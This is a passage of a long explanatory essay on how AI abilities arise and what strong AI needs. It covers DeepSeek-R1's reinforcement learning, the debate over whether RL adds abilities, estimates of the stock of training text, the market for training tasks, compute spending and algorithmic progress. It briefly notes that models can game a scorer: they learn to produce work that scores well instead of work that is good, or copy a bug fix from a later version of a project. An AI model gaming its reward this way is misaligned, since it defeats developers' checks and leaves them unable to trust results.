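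The documents are consistent if Anthropic trained its models on programming in general and on defence in particular, and they became skilled at attack as a result. The attacking skills would then be a by-product, but one much closer to the training than French is to English web pages. Only Anthropic knows what Mythos Preview was trained on, and it has some interest in the answer, because "we didn't train it to do this" makes the company sound less responsible for the skills and its general methods sound more powerful. We would learn much more from a comparison like the one with PaLM, between the same model trained with and without its security environments, than from the wording of an announcement.

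Anthropic also foresaw this kind of ability. It had tracked its models' security skills for years, and the 2025 post predicted fast progress. But Anthropic seems not to have foreseen the size of the improvement. The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, describes "a striking leap" that Anthropic observed in testing, when the model already existed.

Once a developer notices that a model has gained an ability as a by-product of training, it can train later models for or against that ability. According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the same skills while training its next model, Opus 4.7, which turned out less capable at security than Mythos Preview.

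### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-documented case of a developer training for an ability on purpose. DeepSeek wanted a model that could reason through problems in mathematics, programming and science. It first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions.

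For each problem, the model made a group of attempts, 16 in the version that DeepSeek described in *Nature*, and wrote out its thinking before each answer. Simple rules did the scoring. A mathematical answer had to match the known one, a computer program had to pass tests, and there was also a reward for putting the thinking and the answer in the right places. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group, using the formula

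$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt, or away from it if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that problem.

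R1-Zero's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to DeepSeek's first report. (The version in *Nature* gives a final score of 77.9%.) DeepSeek trained for this improvement by rewarding correct answers, but it says the model developed its methods without being told to. Its answers got longer, and it began to check its earlier steps and try other approaches. In one solution it stopped to write that it had reached an "aha moment", then went back over its work.

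R1-Zero's training also had unwelcome by-products: the model mixed Chinese and English in the same solution and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand readable worked examples and rewarded the model for sticking to one language. It then trained the model on about 800,000 further examples and did another round of reinforcement learning. The product people used therefore involved a good deal more design than the experiment.

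It is also unclear how new the self-checking was. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that V3-Base already wrote passages of this kind before any reinforcement learning. They also found a flaw in how the training program averaged over the length of an answer. Long wrong answers received a smaller penalty per token than short ones, which pushed the model towards longer wrong answers. Some of the extra length may therefore have been an unintended effect of this flaw.

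The habit may have come from the training text. In material published with the *Nature* article, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. As with PaLM's translations, the model could learn from these examples without anyone including them deliberately.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws them out

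Researchers argued for much of 2025 about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, the important abilities still come from pretraining and are mostly by-products. If it adds new abilities, developers are creating more of them on purpose.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the main evidence that it mostly draws abilities out, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

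$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Sampling many attempts therefore shows whether the model can solve the problem at all, even if it rarely does.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds. To see how this can happen, suppose one model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and another always solves seven of them but never the other three. The second is far ahead on a single attempt, but after 256 attempts at each problem the first will probably have solved all ten. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems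 they could solve.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offered stranger evidence for the same view. Rewarding one of Alibaba's Qwen models at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. But random rewards mostly failed to help models from other developers. The likely reason, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test questions. Given the first 60% of a question, it could often complete the rest word for word. On newly generated problems, only rewards for correct answers helped consistently.

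Other researchers objected to counting any correct final answer as a success, because a model with hundreds of attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number may reach it through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also required correct reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning then kept its advantage even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so this finding depends on how good the judge was. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in the original models.

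Longer or more carefully chosen training provides better evidence of new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions after pretraining, but it failed some puzzles however many attempts it made, while the trained model did well on them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) used invented rules for rearranging strings of letters, which no model could have seen on the internet. The researchers taught a model each rule separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two rules. The model got better at combining three or more, which it had never practised. Ordinary training on correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

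These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The formula for R1-Zero implies that a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. But once it has learned those, it may begin to solve slightly harder ones, and eventually some that it couldn't solve at the start. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found something like this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using artificial problems so that they knew exactly what the model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. For unfamiliar kinds of problem, pretraining also had to include at least a little relevant material.

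Whether an ability counts as new also matters less than it may seem. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is no use for most jobs, because somebody has to pick out the one good answer from 255 bad ones. If training makes it succeed nine times out of ten, its users have an ability they didn't have before, even if a researcher could have found traces of that ability earlier.

### Side effects of deliberate training

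Translation in GPT-2 and PaLM was entirely a side effect, and GPT-2's developers had even tried to remove the foreign text from its training data. Learning from the prompt was closer to a result that developers had hoped for. DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to do mathematics, and the self-checking that emerged was partly present before that training. Mythos Preview's attacking skills seem to lie between these cases, though only Anthropic can settle how close they were to the training target.

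Havlík would call almost any of these abilities emergent, including some that developers wanted. His example is a network that learns to recognise cats, an ability that belongs to the whole network and not to any single artificial neuron. That may well be true, but someone still deliberately trained the network on pictures of cats.

The language models all got their abilities through large, deliberate training runs. The nearest to an exception is probably TinyZero, a January 2025 project in which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced R1-Zero's self-checking in a number game for less than $30. But they started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family that Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. R1-Zero likewise started with V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. By the approximation given earlier,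 that training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP before the reinforcement learning started.

The Sussex circuit and Chan's character readers showed unplanned or half-planned behaviour on a small scale, but they were very narrow, and somebody built each of them for an experiment. So there is good evidence that abilities can arise as by-products, but none here that anything close to strong AI can arise without a developer who sets out to train a capable model and pays for it.

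## How much data strong AI needs, and whether people must produce it

The developers of those language models paid for chips, electricity and researchers, but they got most of the text free. Other people had already written it to inform one another, sell things or argue. If that text is enough for strong AI, nobody has to produce the data on purpose. But the supply is limited, and developers now spend a lot of money on data that people make for training.

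### From a million words to the whole web

In 2001, researchers mostly trained and compared language programs on a million words of text or less, although hundreds of billions of words were online. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used far more text for one small task, choosing between words that people easily confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Nobody had to label the correct answers, because any well-edited sentence already contains the right word. The programs kept improving as the text grew, and a simple method with more text could beat a more sophisticated one with less.

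In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) turned this into general advice for their field to use the data that exists rather than wait for carefully annotated data that doesn't. Researchers had once been excited to have the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million English words. In 2006, Google released a collection of a trillion words, with counts of every sequence up to five words long. Halevy and colleagues admitted that Google's collection was in some ways a step backwards, since it came from unfiltered web pages full of spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences, but it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus.

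Computer vision lacked ready-made training data, because most photographs on the web don't come with a reliable statement of what they show. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that eventually grew to about 14 million. Most researchers were then trying to improve their algorithms on much smaller collections, and Li had to persuade people that a bigger one was worth years of work. Her team took pictures from the web and paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, to check what each one showed. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet learned from 1.2 million of these pictures. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of new pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up in that year's ImageNet contest, and much of the field soon switched to deep learning.

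ImageNet took deliberate work because people had to supply the labels. Language models don't need this work because, as in Banko and Brill's study, the text already contains the labels. For a language model, the label is the next word in the text.

### What a training run needs

The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.) If a developer spends that much compute on pretraining and uses about 20 tokens per parameter, then $D = 20N$, and the approximation $C \approx 6ND$ becomes

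$$C \approx 120N^2, \qquad N \approx \sqrt{\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{120}} \approx 2 \times 10^{12}, \qquad D \approx 4.1 \times 10^{13}$$

The model would have about 2 trillion parameters and be trained on 41 trillion tokens. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute would need 10 times the text, or about 410 trillion tokens.

Developers often use much more text per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version and nearly 1,900 for the smallest. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 400 tokens for each parameter that the model uses at a time. For a given amount of compute, multiplying the ratio of tokens to parameters by $k$ multiplies the amount of text by $\sqrt{k}$. A developer who used 100 tokens per parameter in the example above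 would therefore need 91 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

Developers also now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, which uses far less human writing, so the calculation probably overstates how much text a model like Grok 4 needs.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public human text exists. They started with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

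$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{11} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

When they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from other researchers' experiments that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. But a model can benefit from reading the same text more than once, and they assumed that repetition could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition has the effect of tripling it, developers have the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens. This matches the researchers' central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

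So there is plenty of text for a model like the one in the example, but a run with a hundred times the compute would need more text than the central estimate of the stock. Epoch AI puts recent growth in compute at about fivefold a year, a rate that gives a hundredfold increase in just under three years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They expected this to happen about a year earlier if developers used five times the usual ratio of text to parameters.

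This forecast has a poor record. In 2022, the same researchers thought there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would use them all by 2024. They assumed that about half of the high-quality text had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections built that way, and that repeating text in training did little harm. The estimate rose thirtyfold in two years, though people hadn't written thirty times as much, because the amount of usable text depends on what developers know how to do with it.

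Epoch AI kept the estimate of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens in *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, and said that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. But it didn't expect them to run out of data altogether by 2030, because they could turn to pictures, video and text written by models. Estimates of how much this would help vary widely. In another analysis, Epoch AI put the total for 2030, including pictures, video and sound, at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. Nobody has a good way to measure how much text an hour of video can replace when training a model to reason.

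Private messages and posts on closed platforms might add about 2,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using this data would also seriously violate people's privacy, and rival companies hold different parts of it.

A great deal of human work goes into the text for pretraining, as Lanier said of translation, but no AI company could have commissioned it all. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, for a year could produce 70 trillion words. That would be enough for about two training runs of the size in the example, and the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

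### What a child hears

People learn from far fewer words than large language models do. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the average college-age person has experienced about 350 million words. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 12 trillion words, or about 34,000 times as many.

One reading of this gap is that present methods are badly flawed. Sutskever made a version of this argument when he compared the two programming students. If he is right, a better method could need far less data, and we know such a method is possible because children use one.

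The other reading is that evolution supplied the missing data, so we should compare a child with a pretrained model. Such a model can also learn a new task from a few examples.

Evolution can't have stored the equivalent of the web in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while 41 trillion tokens of text take up about 160 million megabytes. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning and some useful starting assumptions, but very few facts. So even on the second reading, evolution produced a far more efficient learner, small enough to fit in a genome, which brings that reading closer to the first.

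Both readings leave out what children see and touch, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing word counts may therefore mislead. A child hears "cup" while holding a cup, but a model gets only the text. This difference probably explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it, since children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason without trillions of words.

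We can't tell from this when anyone will find a better method. In a study of verb phrases, researchers trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 150 million tokens of text meant to resemble what people hear and read. Such models are useful for studying how phrases are stored, but they aren't capable enough to do a person's job. Still, the child's example shows that intelligence doesn't require trillions of tokens, even though today's methods do, so we can't rely on a shortage of text to prevent strong AI.

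### Repeating and rewriting text

Repetition is the simplest way to get more from the same text. The developer only has to choose what to repeat and how often, but each repetition helps less than the last. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others. A formula fitted to the results implied that endless repetition would make a collection of text as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Reaching the top of that range would waste a lot of compute.

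A developer can also make a model larger without giving it more text, but according to the scaling law, this doesn't reduce the error caused by having too little text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, the gains from enlarging the model would level off after the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute.

Developers can also have models write the training text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, so quantity is not a problem. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when they repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones, the text became increasingly uniform and unrealistic, an effect called model collapse.

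It happens partly because rare things disappear. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and that a model which has learned this perfectly writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If so, a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn about the disease, and neither can any model after it. A larger sample preserves information about that disease but still loses rarer things, and the losses add up over generations of models.

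The rebuttal is that models collapse this way only if a developer throws the human text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when the researchers added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. Villalobos and colleagues also list mixing human and artificial text among the remedies. No sensible developer would delete the human text, so the original finding is more a reason to avoid a careless procedure than evidence of a limit on what AI can learn.

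Something like this experiment is now happening on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages from crawls between 2019 and 2026. After correcting for errors in AI-writing detectors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. It was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, such as the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked ones, such as those of small local businesses.

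Most older pages written by people remain, and developers can use crawls from before 2022, so AI-generated text is adding to human writing more than replacing it. But new web pages are becoming a less reliable source of human writing, and filtering for it takes more deliberate work than collecting everything did.

Models can also rewrite poor web pages that developers would otherwise discard. *RePro* (2025), a paper on this method, notes that artificial text for pretraining tends to lack variety and drift from real writing. Some systems therefore only let the model tidy a page, for instance by deleting parts of it. This is safer but can't add anything the page didn't already contain.

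### Practice that a program can score

A model that avoids collapse still needs some outside check on which of its outputs are good before it can learn something new from them.

In a game, the rules determine who wins, so a program can learn from the results of its own play. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. From the results, it learned to predict the winner from any position. It used these predictions to search ahead for good moves, and training then made it more likely to choose the moves that the search had favoured. Its opponent improved as it did, so the games remained suitably challenging. People still had to write the rules and the learning program.

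Mathematics and programming allow something similar, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. The human-made data was tiny compared with a pretraining dataset, though R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been pretrained.

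A legal argument or a plan for reorganising a hospital is much harder to score. A second model can do the scoring, but the first may then learn to produce work that scores well instead of work that is good. In such fields, developers still need people to judge the work or to turn parts of it into tasks that a program can score.

### The market for tasks

SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If that is right, the improvements across those models over 18 months came from later training rather than more web text. That training depended on practice tasks, which people mostly have to make.

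Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews in Epoch AI's newsletter with 18 people from AI developers and the companies that supply them with training environments. A typical environment is an imitation of a website, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. These were the usual prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring program | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software work |
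| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The Information reported that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments the following year. At the usual prices, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. This is still much less than developers spend on compute. OpenAI, for example, was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

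Contrary Research, an investor's research service, says that Surge AI, one of the suppliers, draws on more than a million labellers and experts. It also says that human data work has changed at each stage of AI training but "never disappeared". ImageNet's workers only had to recognise what was in a picture, whereas many of today's tasks have to come from doctors, programmers or bankers.

Good tasks are hard to make. Buyers want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, so that it has something to learn from, and may drop the task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The scoring must also be hard to cheat, because a model asked to fix a software bug may copy the fix from a later version of the project. One supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard.

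Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for good tasks. It assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, that the model makes 64 attempts, and that a developer uses the task in five training runs:

$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

A bad $200 task would then waste $2,400 of compute. Mechanize takes its figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* gives 16, which would reduce the total to $600. The argument still holds at $600, though less strongly. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if buyers agree.

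### Does varied practice produce general ability?

To some observers, this market is evidence that strong AI isn't close. In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People can learn new software on the job, without a special training phase for each program.
2. If models will soon be able to do this too, there is little point in paying for environments that teach them to use a browser or Excel.
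3. If they won't, strong AI isn't imminent, because most jobs depend on skills and knowledge specific to one workplace.
4. Developers are paying for these environments, so they seem to expect the second.

Patel illustrates the third step with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that the model would have to be trained for the way her laboratory prepares slides, and then again for the next small task, while a human assistant just needs to be shown what to do.

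The fourth step is the weak one. A company may buy Excel tasks because customers will pay for a model that is good at Excel this year, even if it expects the next model to learn Excel by itself. Or it may be unsure and want to prepare for both possibilities. We can infer little from the spending about what developers believe, and they could be wrong anyway.

Patel considers the reply that developers only need to build an automated AI researcher, which could then discover how to learn as people do. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. This looks a little less implausible now that OpenAI's agents do much of its research work, though under human direction. He grants that it is efficient to train a model on common tools once, before anyone employs it, so that every copy can use them.

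Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, had already offered a different answer. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a separate language model for each task, and it did badly at others. GPT-3 was trained on enough varied text that it could pick up new tasks from its prompt. Barnett et al. expect the same to happen with reinforcement learning when developers train models on thousands of varied environments instead of a few narrow ones. If so, the present need for hand-made tasks is a stage on the way to general learning.

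They estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each, without stopping, would need about six years. To use a thousand times as much compute in the same way, a developer would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, and they suggest 10,000 as a round figure. If each task takes a person eight hours, 10,000 years is about 11 million tasks, costing between $2 billion and $22 billion at the prices above. The largest developers could perhaps afford that, but it would be hard to find enough people to write and check the tasks.

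Barnett and colleagues therefore want to make tasks from software that already exists. In what they call replication training, a model receives a detailed description of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program provides the right answers. Reinforcement learning would then use things that people made for other purposes, as pretraining did with web text. Somebody still has to write good tests, and they doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all work, since a model could become excellent at copying software and remain poor at managing a project.

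The evidence so far is mixed. The experiment with invented rules for rearranging letters suggests that reinforcement learning can produce skills that carry over to harder problems of the same kind. But one of Barber and Denain's suppliers said that practice at mathematics doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Patel also points out that nobody has published a well-fitted trend for reinforcement learning like the scaling laws for pretraining. A developer could test the claim directly by training models on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment and comparing them on software none of them had practised with.

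If every skill needs its own environment, developers will face a problem like the one that defeated Cyc, where the work grows in proportion to the number of things a model has to know. They might avoid this by having models write the environments. Suppliers already do some of this, with poor results. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "everyone" has a model throw together a "buggy website which isn't useful". The bugs should go away as models get better at programming. Judging whether a high score means the job was done well will be harder to automate, and people will probably have to do that for longer than they write the code.

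## How much money and human work it takes, and whether the requirement is shrinking

Even if models learn to write their own training tasks, developers won't save much, because tasks are a small part of the total cost. Compute is the largest expense, and most research compute goes to experiments rather than to training the models that people use.

### What the leading developers spend

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders have to estimate it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

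$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{share of peak used} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to an outside estimate. An Nvidia H800 chip can do at most $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. If such chips ran at a quarter of that speed and cost $2 an hour, the run would take about 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining, 15% to 35% of peak speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour, give a cost of $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost could be higher.

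The final run is also the smaller part of the work. Denain and Wu compared its cost with everything each company spent on research compute:

| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion (estimate) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% |

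The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending rather than of FLOP, and chips sit idle more often during experiments. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

If finding out what works costs several times as much as doing it, a company that can learn what works from others should need much less money. MiniMax, which is some way behind the leaders, fits this pattern because it spent a larger share on final training runs. Z.ai is also behind but doesn't fit the pattern. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

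According to Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this (66%) went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. The split is partly an estimate because Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool. According to the investment research site Sacra, the company spent another $9.86 billion in the third quarter alone, some of it on expensive short-term capacity.

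Anthropic's contracts for future computing capacity are much larger. Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals to roughly $800 billion, while Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives $900.9 billion for all long-term commitments and leases, mostly for computing. These totals are not the price of strong AI, because the same chips will also be used to answer customers' questions, some of the deals run until 2036, and Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceX's AI business at 90 days' notice from early 2027. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

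Technology companies' capital spending, at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, is an even looser measure of the effort. It has paid for AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. Most of the chips were used for other purposes, such as running other companies' products.

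The workforce is small by comparison, but expensive. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Its headcount, which includes salespeople and lawyers, grew about 2.7 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models.

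Anthropic can increasingly pay for its AI development out of sales. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but an operating loss over the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Brooks and Lanier were right that AI takes an enormous effort, but that effort is much easier to sustain when it earns money than when it depends on outside funders.

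### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually compare the compute and performance of models from different years, then attribute any improvement that compute can't explain to better methods.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given performance fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, and estimated that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. A researcher at MIRI got a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The researcher drew a line through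 the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the time it takes to fall a thousandfold is

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln r}$$

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 6.3 |
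| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | 6 times | 3.9 |
| MIRI, low | Cheapest way to catch up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2.5 |
| MIRI, high | Cheapest way to catch up, 2023–2025 | 60 times | 1.7 |

Even if chips got no cheaper, a thousandfold fall in the computation needed would cut the cost of a $1.1 billion training run to $1.1 million, which a university department could afford.

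The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figure includes post-training, which has improved a lot since 2023, while the 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. The MIRI figure also measures progress in catching up with an existing ability, which is easier than reaching it first because the developer can copy published methods and may be able to train on the leading model's answers. Some of the apparent gain may also come from training later models for the tests, or on the test questions themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader called the figure an overestimate but accepted that his reasons didn't apply to the part of the analysis based on pretraining.

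The data are poor, too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. It adds that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, some of the saving in compute is offset by the work people do to filter or produce the data.

So we shouldn't read a date for strong AI off the table. The MIRI figures come from only about two years of unusually fast change, and some kinds of improvement have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's speed can at most run twice as fast on that chip. More importantly, each row gives the time until today's performance becomes cheap, and nobody knows how much compute strong AI would take with today's methods. If it would take a million times as much as Grok 4, a thousandfold fall in the compute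 needed would still leave it out of everyone's reach.

### Whether small developers get the same savings

Most of these estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses roughly the formula

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute, and $k$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If new methods raise $b$, a student with one chip saves the same fraction as OpenAI. If they raise $k$, the developers with the most compute gain the most. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried a similar variation in their 2024 study and left it out of their main results because it seemed to make little difference.

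Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion by running experiments rather than comparing published models. They trained small networks, removed recent improvements and measured how much more compute the networks needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements and the switch from the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, to the transformer together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

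That was far too little to explain the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, but for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. They extended both trends to the budgets of 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and got:

- a factor of 352 from switching to transformers
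- a factor of 3.7 from dividing compute between model size and text in the way that the Chinchilla study recommended
- a factor of about 2.6 from everything else

Multiplying these together gives a gain of roughly 3,360 times. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both help more when a developer has more compute. With only $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over a decade could be as little as 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected under Moore's law. At 20-fold per decade, the compute required would take about 23 years to fall by a factor of a thousand.

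The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, which roughly halves the compute needed at any size. A series of ever larger models of this kind appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, with no improvement from year to year.

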